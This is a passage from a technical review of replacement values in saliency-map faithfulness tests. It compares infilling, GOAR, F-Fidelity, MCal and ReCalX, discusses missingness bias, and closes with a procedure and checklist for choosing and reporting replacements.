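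Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,533 ImageNet photographs, using generated content as the replacement. Lowering the class score took fewer replaced pixels with FIDO maps based on generated content than with maps based on the mean colour, blur or noise. They concede that the map made with the same generator as the test may have had an advantage. Maps made with a different generator, or with a simple local average, also beat those made with the older replacements, so the shared generator doesn't fully explain the result.

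Agarwal and Nguyen use a picture of a freight car to illustrate why realistic content matters. Greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in view. Covering part of the car itself with a grey square lowered it only to 0.391.

They next removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and ran a classifier on the edited images. The classifier had classified 92.3 per cent of the originals correctly.

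| What fills the bird's area | Still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Generated background | 8.9 |
| Random noise | 4.4 |

They conclude that generated content removes the evidence more effectively than blur or grey. But noise lowers accuracy even further while leaving the silhouette visible, so low accuracy can't be measuring removal alone. Noise may simply disturb the classifier more. The 8.9 per cent may reflect backgrounds that suggest a species, such as open water, as well as traces of the bird.

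Generators also fail predictably. The generator used in both papers was trained to fill holes in a scene. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used the generator to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks. This failure affects insertion and sufficiency tests most.

Picard and colleagues object to infilling even when it works perfectly. They adapt a well-known example in which a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map marks the snow, but once the snow is masked, the generator uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output stays the same, so the map looks wrong. If a map wrongly marks the dog, the generator replaces the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence for a husky. They conclude that a replacement value should not depend on the image.

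Infilling has the same weakness with snow as input marginalisation has with predictable words, because one patch adds almost no information to the rest of a snowfield. If a classifier uses snow, infilling hides this until almost all the snow has been removed. Interpolation has a milder version of the problem, since it fills a gap surrounded by white pixels with white.

### GOAR: moving the image instead of replacing pixels

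Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) abandon replacement values in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. They object that a pixel stays fully informative until the test removes it. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One saliency map scores these pixels (1, 2) and another (2, 1). A retrained network can still tell the images apart until both pixels are removed, so ROAR can't distinguish the two maps.

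GOAR treats the map v as a direction and subtracts it from the whole image:

shifted image = x − v

The subtraction leaves a faint imprint of the map, which a retrained network could learn to recognise. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, which turns noisy images into clean ones, to restore a natural-looking picture. A new network is then trained on these pictures, and the test counts the examples that this network has misclassified at any shift strength tried so far. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than a random direction, so the imprint did affect the results.

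In one experiment, Park and colleagues used artificial data with 64 features, all equally informative about two classes, and mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct map. GOAR gave the noisier maps lower scores, while ROAR and ROAD scored them all the same, which Park and colleagues count as a failure of ROAR and ROAD. But if all 64 features matter equally, every ranking of them is equally good, and a test of rankings should give them all the same score. A single intact feature is also enough to classify more than 96 per cent of these examples, which leaves little for any removal test to measure.

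On tabular data, GOAR agreed with the known correct explanations far better than ROAR did. For a set of credit applications, the correlation with one measure of agreement was 0.95 for GOAR and −0.63 for ROAR. The correct explanations come from simple models such as logistic regression, where the weights are both the explanation and the direction of the gradient. GOAR also favours gradients for the same reason as the test by Nielsen and colleagues, which adds the map to the image. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did come out best on nearly everything.

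Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank them. Most users of a saliency map want that ranking, so GOAR is better suited to checking whether a map points in a direction that changes the class.

### Cheaper retraining and random masks

Two later proposals still adapt the network but change how they do it. Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked features, replace the others, and fine-tune only the network's last layer. This makes redundant clues matter less, because a correct map needs to preserve only the clues the network already uses. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, the method is 100 times faster than full retraining.

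Keeping features does not prevent leakage, however. Rong and colleagues describe a map that hides pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network identifies the class from the mask, so the map gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Freezing the earlier layers should limit this because they can't learn to detect masks, but the last layer can still use any information about the mask's shape that they already capture.

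Cai and colleagues also criticise the replacement values in ROAD and GOAR. They argue that a test can be biased if it does not use the map's own reference. Using the map's own reference makes sense when checking a single map, but not when comparing maps with different references.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the leak by fine-tuning the network on random masks that don't depend on the class or on any map, so one fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. The test removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, never more than were hidden during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning hid up to 100 of 1,000 pixels and the map marks 400, the test removes at most 100 of those 400 at a time.

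To check the test itself, they took a reasonable map and mixed in more and more noise, so that they knew the correct ranking. The table shows how well each test recovered that ranking, with the signs reversed so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the opposite order. "Partial removal" is the same random removal without fine-tuning.

| Dataset and starting map | Full removal, no retraining | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
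|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR put the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-100. Leakage is a plausible cause, because Grad-CAM marks compact regions whose outline a retrained network can learn, and noise breaks up that outline. In three of the four rows, removing only part of the marked region was enough to recover the correct order, and fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. So an experimenter who can't retrain or fine-tune a network can still gain a good deal by removing fewer pixels at a time, chosen at random from the top of the ranking.

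## Correcting predictions that masking has shifted

An experimenter can also correct the network's output after masking, without retraining the network or infilling the image. This takes little computation and needs no access to the weights. It can work only if masking distorts the output in a regular way, as it does for many classifiers.

### Photographs classified as crosswords

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded which classes a ResNet-50 then predicted. When half of each photograph was black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The photographs showed none of these objects, but the scattered black squares resembled a crossword grid.

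Missingness bias is a systematic shift of predictions towards certain classes, caused by the masking itself. An unfamiliar input could cause errors in any direction, whereas missingness bias makes the model assign very different images to the same few classes.

Lost evidence explains little of the shift, because the ResNet changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the original class. Replacing the squares with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel (a form of range resampling) gave results close to those for black. Only blur, which hides less of the image, reduced the bias.

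The bias also makes explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions for any two colours agreed barely more than random choices would. They then ran a deletion test with four maps: the ResNet's own, one from a second training run, one from a different kind of network, and a random one. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. Masking any part of the image did so much damage that the test could not distinguish a real map from a random one.

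### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer does not need a complete grid of pixels. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that combines the patch's content with its position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop half the patches by deleting 98 tokens after adding the positions. Blackening the same patches would leave all 196 tokens in place, and the attention layers could carry information from the black patches into the other tokens.

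Dropping the masked patches kept a small vision transformer's predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. The model's own LIME map also did best in the deletion test, ahead of the map from a second training run. Deleting patches according to the ResNet's map or the random one changed few predictions. The LIME maps necessarily stopped depending on the fill colour, because dropping patches uses no colour.

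The main comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding patches. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blackened patches for the transformer. This gave far less bias than with the ResNet, and dropping them instead reduced it further, so a good part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites earlier findings that vision transformers keep up to 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with 80 per cent of the input blacked out.

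Balasubramanian adds that dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to both the fill colour and the shape of the mask. This is certainly true of the fill colour, but the claim about shape is too strong, because the remaining tokens keep their positions, and those positions reveal the shape of the gap. A network retrained on dropped patches could still learn from that shape.

Researchers disagree about whether dropping patches is enough without further training. Jain and colleagues retrained their transformer with half the patches missing and found that it behaved much as before, so they consider retraining unnecessary. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also treats dropping as free of missingness bias. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which hides patches by blocking attention, recommends training or fine-tuning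 with random masks so that the network behaves sensibly when patches are missing.

### Measuring the shift

Jain and colleagues tracked how evenly the predictions were spread, using entropy. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a KL divergence instead. Let p be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to a class, and q the share of masked inputs:

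missingness bias = D(q ‖ p) = the sum over all classes of q × ln(q/p)

Suppose a model labels half of a set of brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", and masking changes this to 80 per cent "healthy" and 20 per cent "tumour". Then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Swapping q and p would give 0.22, so a report should state the direction. When the clean predictions are evenly spread, the divergence equals the fall in entropy.

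The measure counts totals, so it can miss errors that cancel. If masking turns 20 "healthy" predictions into "tumour" and 20 "tumour" predictions into "healthy", 40 predictions have changed but the missingness bias is 0.

### MCal: one linear layer on a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues correct the shift with MCal, which adds a small linear layer after the model and leaves the model's own weights fixed. If z is the list of logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities, the corrected logits are

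R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square matrix and b adds a constant to each class. Four classes need 20 numbers in total. To fit them, MCal takes pairs of clean and masked inputs and minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected output for the masked input and the class that the model predicted for the clean one. It uses no true labels.

In one illustration, a model gives a masked scan a 70 per cent probability of "healthy" and 30 per cent of "tumour", and correction changes these to 40 and 60 per cent. Adding 1.25 to the "tumour" logit would produce this change. The correction depends only on the logits, so two masked scans with the same logits get the same correction, whatever the masks cover.

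The loss is convex in W and b, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a local minimum worse than the best one. Many settings of W and b are equally good, since adding 1 to every entry of b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues are therefore not quite right that training always reaches the same solution. Convexity guarantees only the best fit to the training pairs. With 1,000 classes, the layer has about a million parameters and can overfit, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest a penalty or a diagonal W in such cases.

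The shift usually depends on how much of the input is missing. The method therefore fits a separate corrector for each masking rate, in steps of a sixteenth for images and a tenth for text and tables, and applies to each input the corrector with the closest rate.

#### Results on medical data

The experiments cover three kinds of medical data. A vision transformer classifies brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), with black patches replacing the masked parts. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with the string UNKWORDS replacing hidden words. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, classifies three tabular datasets, with the mean replacing masked values.

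The table gives the missingness bias in thousandths of a nat, averaged over masking rates. On this scale, a shift from 50/50 to 80/20 is 193. "Other replacement" means the mean colour for images, removal for words and the mean value for tabular data. "Architecture" means blocking attention to hidden patches or words, or using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values. The complete figures come from an earlier submitted version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

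| Dataset | No correction | Other replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 118 | 151 | 0.67 | 140 | 7.43 |
| CheXpert | 170 | 97 | 26.7 | 150 | 8.82 |
| BreakHis | 187 | 420 | 21.9 | 154 | 4.29 |
| MedQA | 161 | 150 | 170 | 26.8 | 0.94 |
| MedMCQA | 189 | 259 | 152 | 140 | 9.01 |
| PhysioNet | 117 | 120 | 5.59 | 81.4 | 5.01 |
| Breast Cancer | 102 | 144 | 5.68 | 213 | 0.02 |
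| Cardiotocography | 106 | 70.2 | 6.61 | 285 | 3.35 |

MCal leaves the smallest shift on seven of the eight datasets, though on PhysioNet it and retraining are nearly equal. On the eighth, brain scans, retraining leaves a shift eleven times smaller than MCal does. The comparison gives MCal an advantage, because it has a separate corrector for each masking rate while a single retrained model has to handle all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that one corrector for all rates usually does worse than retraining. With longer training runs on the tabular data, retraining sometimes beat MCal too. There is good evidence that MCal is quick to fit (at most five seconds per fit in one experiment) and competitive with retraining, but weaker evidence that it is better.

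Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the descriptions. For tabular data, "no correction" and "other replacement" both fill gaps with the mean, so their columns should match, but they differ by up to 42 thousandths. The full comparison also includes temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number. This can't change which class comes first, so it shouldn't change the missingness bias. Yet on MedMCQA the bias rises from 189 to 781, which suggests an error or a difference in the evaluation. Discrepancies of this size wouldn't erase most of MCal's gains, but they could erase its lead over retraining on the tabular datasets.

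### When a shift is the right answer

A low missingness bias is desirable only if masking should not have shifted the predictions. Suppose 50 of 100 brain scans contain a tumour, and random masks cover it completely in 20 of them. A tumour is then visible in only 30 scans. The best possible reader would label the other 70 "healthy", which gives a missingness bias of 0.08 nats. To bring the bias to 0, the reader would have to label 20 of those 70 scans "tumour" without any evidence of which 20 had one.

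The measure goes wrong here because it counts only the most likely class. A well-informed reader would give each of the 70 scans a 20/70 chance of containing a hidden tumour. The average probability of a tumour over all 100 scans is then

(30 × 1 + 70 × 20/70) / 100 = 0.5

If a model's probabilities are right given what is visible, their average over masked inputs equals the true share of each class, as it does before masking. A shift in the average probabilities is therefore a fault, but the predicted classes can shift even when the probabilities are right.

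MCal's training loss is better than its measure in this respect. Cross-entropy is lowest when the corrector gives the ambiguous scans a probability of 20/70, so a well-fitted corrector would still label them "healthy", which would worsen its score in the table. This could also partly explain why blocking attention looks so poor on brain scans, where it gives 140 against 118 for black patches. If blocking attention hides tumours properly, some of the remaining shift is correct. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values also raised the shift on two datasets, but there it may simply work badly.

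Sridhar and colleagues show that some of the shift on brain scans is an error. In their examples, the model's prediction changes to "healthy" while the tumour is still visible, and the skew persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. They also report that correction raised accuracy at every masking rate, which rearranging the totals alone could not do. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the model's mistakes on clean inputs can mislead the corrector. But in the main comparison they mask patches at random and don't separate scans with a covered tumour from the rest, so the results can't show how much of the 118 is an error.

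### Whether the correction hides a real fall

MCal is designed to recover the original prediction from a masked input, whereas a deletion test measures how far masking shifts the model's output from that prediction. Suppose the model gives a scan a 0.95 probability of "tumour", and the corrector again adds 1.25 to the "tumour" logit at the test's masking rate.

| Patches hidden | Probability of "tumour", uncorrected | Corrected |
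|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Those over the tumour | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The same number elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Correction reduces the misleading fall in probability when irrelevant patches are hidden, from 0.25 to 0.06, but it also reduces the fall when the tumour is hidden, from 0.65 to 0.35. The tumour patches still rank as more important, because adding a constant to one of two logits preserves the order of the probabilities. With more than two classes, W can mix the logits and change that order. The experimenter therefore has to compare the corrected fall with the fall in a random-order control, using the same masking rate and the same corrector.

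The experiments don't show whether MCal hides real falls in the prediction. On brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP maps (SHAP estimates Shapley values) and found lower sufficiency after correction, which they take as a sign of better maps. Their "sensitivity" measure, which has the same formula as comprehensiveness, also fell. They interpret this as robustness, because the model depends less on its top-ranked features. But in a test of saliency maps, lower comprehensiveness is a worse score, and a corrector that concealed the loss of real evidence would also lower it.

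Both scores could also fall simply because the corrector shrinks the logits. The formulas use f, which the paper defines as the model's raw logits, so a corrector that halves all the logits for both clean and masked inputs would halve sufficiency and sensitivity without changing the ranking of the features. Reporting probabilities and a random-order control would help to rule this out. A direct test would use scans with outlined tumours and compare how far the corrected prediction falls when the mask covers the tumour with how far it falls when the mask covers an equal area elsewhere.

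MCal fits its correction on random masks, which often leave part of a tumour visible, whereas a good saliency map selects the patches that cover the tumour. A correction that suits random masks may therefore be too large for masks based on the map.

Corrected explanations also describe the model and corrector together. When Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on an exam question about a drug's side effects, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) became more important in the LIME map. This change makes medical sense, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on the word.

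### Correcting confidence instead of the class

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study a related fault: a network that is calibrated on complete images can be badly overconfident on masked ones. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct.

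They show how this distorts the importance of a set of features S. Let the predictive power of S be the fall in the model's average cross-entropy when S becomes visible, starting from an input with everything masked. Then

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The information is what we can learn about the true class from the model's output when only S is visible. The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The baseline bias is the KL divergence between the true class shares and the model's output for a fully masked input. It is 0 only if the two are equal, so an uninformative replacement value must make the model output exactly the class shares when the whole input is masked.

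Suppose two classes are equally common, but the model gives one of them a probability of 80 per cent when the image is fully masked. The baseline bias is then 0.22 nats. A set of features that contains no information about the class but brings the output back to 50/50 would get a predictive power of 0.22 nats.

Decker and colleagues also bound how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single input, but the bound is too loose to be useful. At 95 per cent confidence, it allows a mean squared error of 4.9 even when the calibration error is 0. Shapley values of class probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4.

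Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature that depends on the share of features masked. A temperature of 2, for example, lowers a confidence of 90 per cent in a two-class task to 75. They fit each temperature on 2,000 masked versions of 200 validation inputs, using the true labels. Dividing by a temperature keeps the classes in the same order, so ReCalX never replaces one predicted class with another, but it also can't undo a shift towards "healthy" in the predicted classes, which MCal can.

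The next table gives the largest calibration error at any masking level on ImageNet, in nats.

| Network | Replacement | No correction | One temperature, fitted on complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Zero | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer | Zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Vision transformer | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

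Replacing masked pixels with blur gives a much smaller error than replacing them with zero for the transformer, but the choice of replacement makes almost no difference for the ResNet. Calibrating the transformer on complete images made its calibration worse on masked ones, so a model that is well calibrated in ordinary use may still be poorly calibrated in a deletion test. ReCalX did less well on one tabular dataset, where it lowered the largest error by only 7 per cent.

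Decker and colleagues also found that maps computed with ReCalX changed less in response to small changes in the input. They call this measure "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to the score of that name in the MCal experiments. Greater stability is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a map is correct.

Stronger evidence comes from their version of ROAR for tabular data, which ranks features by Shapley values averaged over 1,000 examples. On an electricity-price dataset, removing the top three features and retraining raised the loss by 33 per cent when the ranking used ReCalX and by 24 per cent when it didn't. The retrained models don't use ReCalX, so it can't have produced this difference by adjusting their outputs. The test still can't show whether the original model used those features.

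## Choosing, checking and reporting a replacement value

No replacement value suits every test, but an experimenter can rule out bad ones before any results come in. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the question.
2. Find out whether the data have a known empty value.
3. If they don't, pick at least two replacements that fail in different ways.
4. Check them on the model.
5. Run the test with each of them.
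6. Report the replacement values along with the scores.

The choice should come before the results, because someone who has seen the scores can favour their own method without meaning to.

### The question and the candidates

A hospital that wants to know which parts of an X-ray its classifier uses needs to test that same classifier, with its weights fixed. A researcher who wants to know which parts of X-rays contain information about a disease is asking about the data, so it makes sense to train a new network on masked images.

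The experimenter also has to decide which output to record. A deletion test can track a class's logit or its probability, and the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. The *API* page on metrics in the documentation for Xplique, a software library for saliency maps, notes that papers differ on this choice and that it affects which methods rank best.

MNIST and synthetic time series have a known empty value, but photographs, sentences and recorded sensor readings rarely do.

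If no replacement is free of weaknesses, the experimenter needs several whose weaknesses differ. The mean colour removes detail but leaves blank patches with sharp edges. Interpolation from neighbouring pixels avoids the edges but can restore the evidence that was masked. If a map does well with both, neither weakness is likely to explain its score. Black and the mean colour are a poor pair because both leave blank patches. Zero and the mean can be the same colour after rescaling, in which case the experimenter runs one test twice. For text, the experimenter can pair deleting words, which closes the gap, with blocking attention to them, which keeps it. At least one replacement should also differ from any used to make the maps.

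### Six checks

There are no agreed thresholds for these checks, so the pass conditions are rules of thumb.

| Check | Pass condition | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a fully masked input | Class probabilities are close to the class shares in the training data | The model is confident of one class |
| Shift in class frequencies | Average class probabilities under random masking stay close to those on complete inputs | Predictions pile up in a few classes, such as crossword puzzle |
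| Random-order control | For every model, the map beats each of ten random orders | Random order lowers the output almost as fast as the map |
| Mask detection | A small network finds the replaced pixels little better than chance | It finds a constant colour almost perfectly |
| Agreement between removal orders | The map beats random order in both directions | It beats random order in only one |
| Agreement across replacements | The main claim holds for every replacement that passed the other checks | A different method wins each time |

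The fully masked input is the quickest to check. Suppose a model that classifies brain scans gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95 when every patch is black, although half of its training scans showed a tumour. Masking a healthy scan can then hardly lower its "healthy" score, so even a perfect map has a flat deletion curve, while almost any map has a steep one on tumour scans. Averaging over all scans would hide this difference. The check matters most for insertion and sufficiency tests, where most of the input can be artificial. A deletion test that stops after masking 15 per cent of the image stays far from a fully masked input, so a replacement that fails this check may still work for that test.

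One can measure the shift in class frequencies by masking inputs at random at each rate the test will use. Average probabilities are a better guide than counts of predicted classes, because those counts can legitimately change when the masks hide evidence. An average probability of 10 per cent over 500 inputs has a standard error of up to 1.3 percentage points, so a shift of one point may be due to chance.

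Each model needs its own random-order control. Suppose a deletion test on two networks gives these areas, where lower is better for a map:

| | Map | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Network B | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Network B's map has the lower area, but masking any inputs harms that network more. Subtracting each map's area from the random-order area gives network A the larger gain. As shares of the random-order area, the gains are 38 and 40 per cent, so the two maps may be about equally good. A paper should therefore report both areas for each network, not just the difference.

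Plain accuracy is misleading in the mask detection check. If a tenth of the pixels are replacements, a detector that labels every pixel "original" is 90 per cent accurate. It is better to average the detector's accuracy on replaced pixels and its accuracy on original pixels, because chance is then 50 per cent. A detectable mask is a serious fault if the test involves retraining, since the new network can learn the class from the mask's shape. If the network is fixed, a detectable mask is only a warning, and the class frequencies show whether it does any harm.

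A map can pass the removal-order check in one direction and fail it in the other. Suppose the area is 0.25 with the most important features removed first, 0.38 with the least important removed first, and 0.40 in random order. The map ranks some important features highly, but the ones it ranks last matter about as much as features picked at random. The map may be the cause, but if the problem disappears with another replacement value, the original value is the more likely cause.

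### When two rankings agree

Suppose an experimenter tests five methods with two replacements and gets these ranks:

| Method | Mean colour | Interpolation | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings of n methods agree:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

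The best and worst methods have both changed, even though the correlation is 0.8. Five methods have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them correlate with the first ranking at 0.8 or more, so a random order would reach at least 0.8 one time in 15. The ranking 1-4-3-2-5 has a lower correlation with the first ranking, 0.6, but keeps the same best and worst methods. A paper should therefore print the rankings as well as the correlation.

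If A and B swap ranks when the replacement changes, the average per-image difference between them and its standard error show whether the swap is larger than the noise. If A leads by 0.004 with the mean colour and B leads by 0.006 with interpolation, both with a standard error of 0.005, the two methods are tied, but both can still be better than C. If the leads are 0.05 instead, the winner depends on the replacement, and the paper shouldn't name a single best method.

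Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for saliency methods that disagree, and it also works for comparing replacement values. The first step is to confirm that both runs use the same output and features, the second is to compare the references, and the third is to rerun with more samples to measure the approximation error. A disagreement is worth interpreting only if it remains after these steps. The software library attribench makes the comparison easy because one call runs the deletion test for a list of replacements and output functions.

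### How many random draws to average

With a random replacement, such as range resampling, the same image and map give a different score each time. The number of draws needed depends on whether the result concerns one image or a whole dataset. Let W be the standard deviation between draws for one image, B the standard deviation between images once the noise from the draws has averaged out, m the number of draws per image and N the number of images. Then

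standard error for one image = W / √m

standard error for the dataset = √[ (B² + W²/m) / N ]

Suppose W is 0.10, B is 0.20 and N is 500.

| Draws per image | Standard error, one image | Standard error, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0092 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.0090 |

Using 25 draws is well worth the computation for a single image, but it hardly reduces the standard error for the dataset, because most of the spread comes from differences between images. Using 1,000 images with one draw each would lower that standard error to 0.0071 with less than a tenth of the computation. A pilot run of ten draws on a few dozen images gives an estimate of W. Reaching a standard error of e for one image then takes (W/e)² draws.

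The average must be over the model's outputs, not over the replacement images. Averaging 25 uniform draws for each pixel before running the model gives an almost even mid-grey, which is a different replacement. Comparisons between maps should use one complete random image per draw for all the maps, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them.

A report should give the number of draws, the spread between draws and the standard error across images. These figures don't capture how much the result varies between training runs, so a claim that a training method improves saliency maps also requires training several networks with different seeds and reporting the spread in their results. During training, one draw per image at each step is enough, because each image gets new random values in every epoch.

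### Software defaults

Many tests use the software's default replacement value. The table shows the documented defaults of three widely used libraries, Quantus, Captum and Xplique. The captions "black" and "mean" are the libraries' own names.

| Library and test | Default replacement |
|---|---|
| Quantus, pixel flipping (a deletion test) | "black" |
| Quantus, region perturbation (deletion by patches) | "black" |
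| Quantus, IROF (deletion by image segments) | "mean" |
| Quantus, ROAD | Interpolation with noise of 0.01 |
| Captum's *Feature Ablation* | 0 |
| Captum, infidelity | None; the user supplies a function |
| Xplique's *Deletion* (version 1.1.0) | 0 |
| Xplique, insertion (version 1.0.1) | 0 |

If the pipeline has subtracted the dataset's mean, a default replacement value of 0 produces average grey rather than black. For example, Captum's tutorial *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions* normalizes a photograph of bottles and monitors with ImageNet's means and standard deviations, then removes one group of objects at a time without setting a replacement value. The default therefore fills each removed area with ImageNet's mean colour, a slightly warm mid-grey.

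For its closing check, the tutorial paints the bottles and the borders around the objects black in the original photograph, before rescaling. The top prediction changes from wine bottle (0.125) to desktop computer (0.109). This supports the finding that the bottles mattered, but it doesn't repeat the first test, because it uses a different colour and removes two groups at once. To get black on the rescaled image, the user has to supply −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 for red, green and blue. Converting one masked image back to ordinary colours and looking at it would catch most mistakes of this kind.

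The "black" option in Quantus may not produce black. Quantus calculates the value from the image array, but the documentation doesn't give the formula. If it uses the smallest value in the array, as seems likely, a foggy photograph without dark pixels would get grey patches. The same function also accepts a number or an array, so users can set the replacement value exactly.

Quantus also offers noise functions, but their defaults are far too weak for a deletion test. According to the documentation, the uniform noise function adds a value between −0.02 and 0.02 to each pixel, and the Gaussian one has a standard deviation of 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, both leave the picture almost unchanged. A user who expects range resampling would find that altering the pixels ranked highest by any map does not lower the output, and might wrongly blame the maps. The noise in the library's version of ROAD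 is also 0.01, a tenth of what Rong and colleagues used.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps. They do not present it as a standard that the field has adopted. Six items directly concern replacement values, and the right-hand column applies them to an imaginary deletion test.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
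| R1 | Model and output | ResNet50; probability of the class predicted for the complete image |
| R2 | What counts as a feature | 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ranked by summed absolute gradient |
| R3 | Reference used by the map | None, because the map is a plain gradient |
| R4 | What an absent feature means | The mean colour in one run and interpolated pixels in the other |
| R7 | Samples, seeds and variance | 500 images, ten random orders, standard errors across images |
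| R9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Deletion in both orders, and the change in the map after a small change to the image |

The other four items cover the path or sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, sanity checks (such as whether the map changes when the model's weights are random), and known failure modes.

The checklist has a gap in how it covers replacement values. One of its two completed examples describes integrated gradients on ImageNet with a blurred reference, 200 steps and an insertion score of 0.74, but omits the starting image of the insertion test. That image may have been the same blur, but the example doesn't confirm this, and the score can't be reproduced without it. Item R9 should therefore include the replacement value used in the test, given as a number on the original colour scale, along with the share of the input masked and the number of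 steps. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus as the reference software, but naming the library isn't enough because its default replacement value differs from one test to another.

They also advise that a zero reference is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more suitable. This advice is too general, because a zero reference can be the mean image when photographs are rescaled.

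### How researchers did this in 2026

Random-order controls are now common, but testing with a second replacement value is not. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine images and text. They set the highest-ranked 5 to 30 per cent of the features to zero, kept the sequence length unchanged, averaged over three seeds and ran a random control for both architectures they compared. The zeros replace the internal vectors that an encoder computed for each word or image patch, so a zero here does not mean a black patch or a blank word.

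In a further test on film genres, they masked pairs of one word and one image patch, all from the top tenth of the features. Masking the pairs with the highest interaction scores lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.679 to 0.560. Masking random pairs from the same pool lowered it to 0.570, which is 91 per cent of the fall, so the interaction scores explained far less than they would have appeared to without this control.

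In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) tested models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They mask an electrode by replacing its signal with a mean value, and a stretch of time by replacing it with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. They adjust each map's score by subtracting the result of masking in random order. They also mask one electrode at a time and correlate the fall in output with the map's ranking. For one model on recordings of healthy people, this correlation was 0.981 for integrated gradients and −0.339 for Grad-CAM.

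Choosing a replacement for each kind of feature is sensible, but each kind gets only one. If the mean is taken over time, the masked electrode becomes a flat line, which can look like a disconnected sensor. Ma and Wang worry that such models may rely on faulty electrodes, so a model might respond to the apparent fault as well as to the missing brain activity. Repeating the electrode test with matched noise would help separate these two effects. Ma and Wang also measure how well different saliency methods agree, but this doesn't test the replacement, and methods can agree because they share a weakness.

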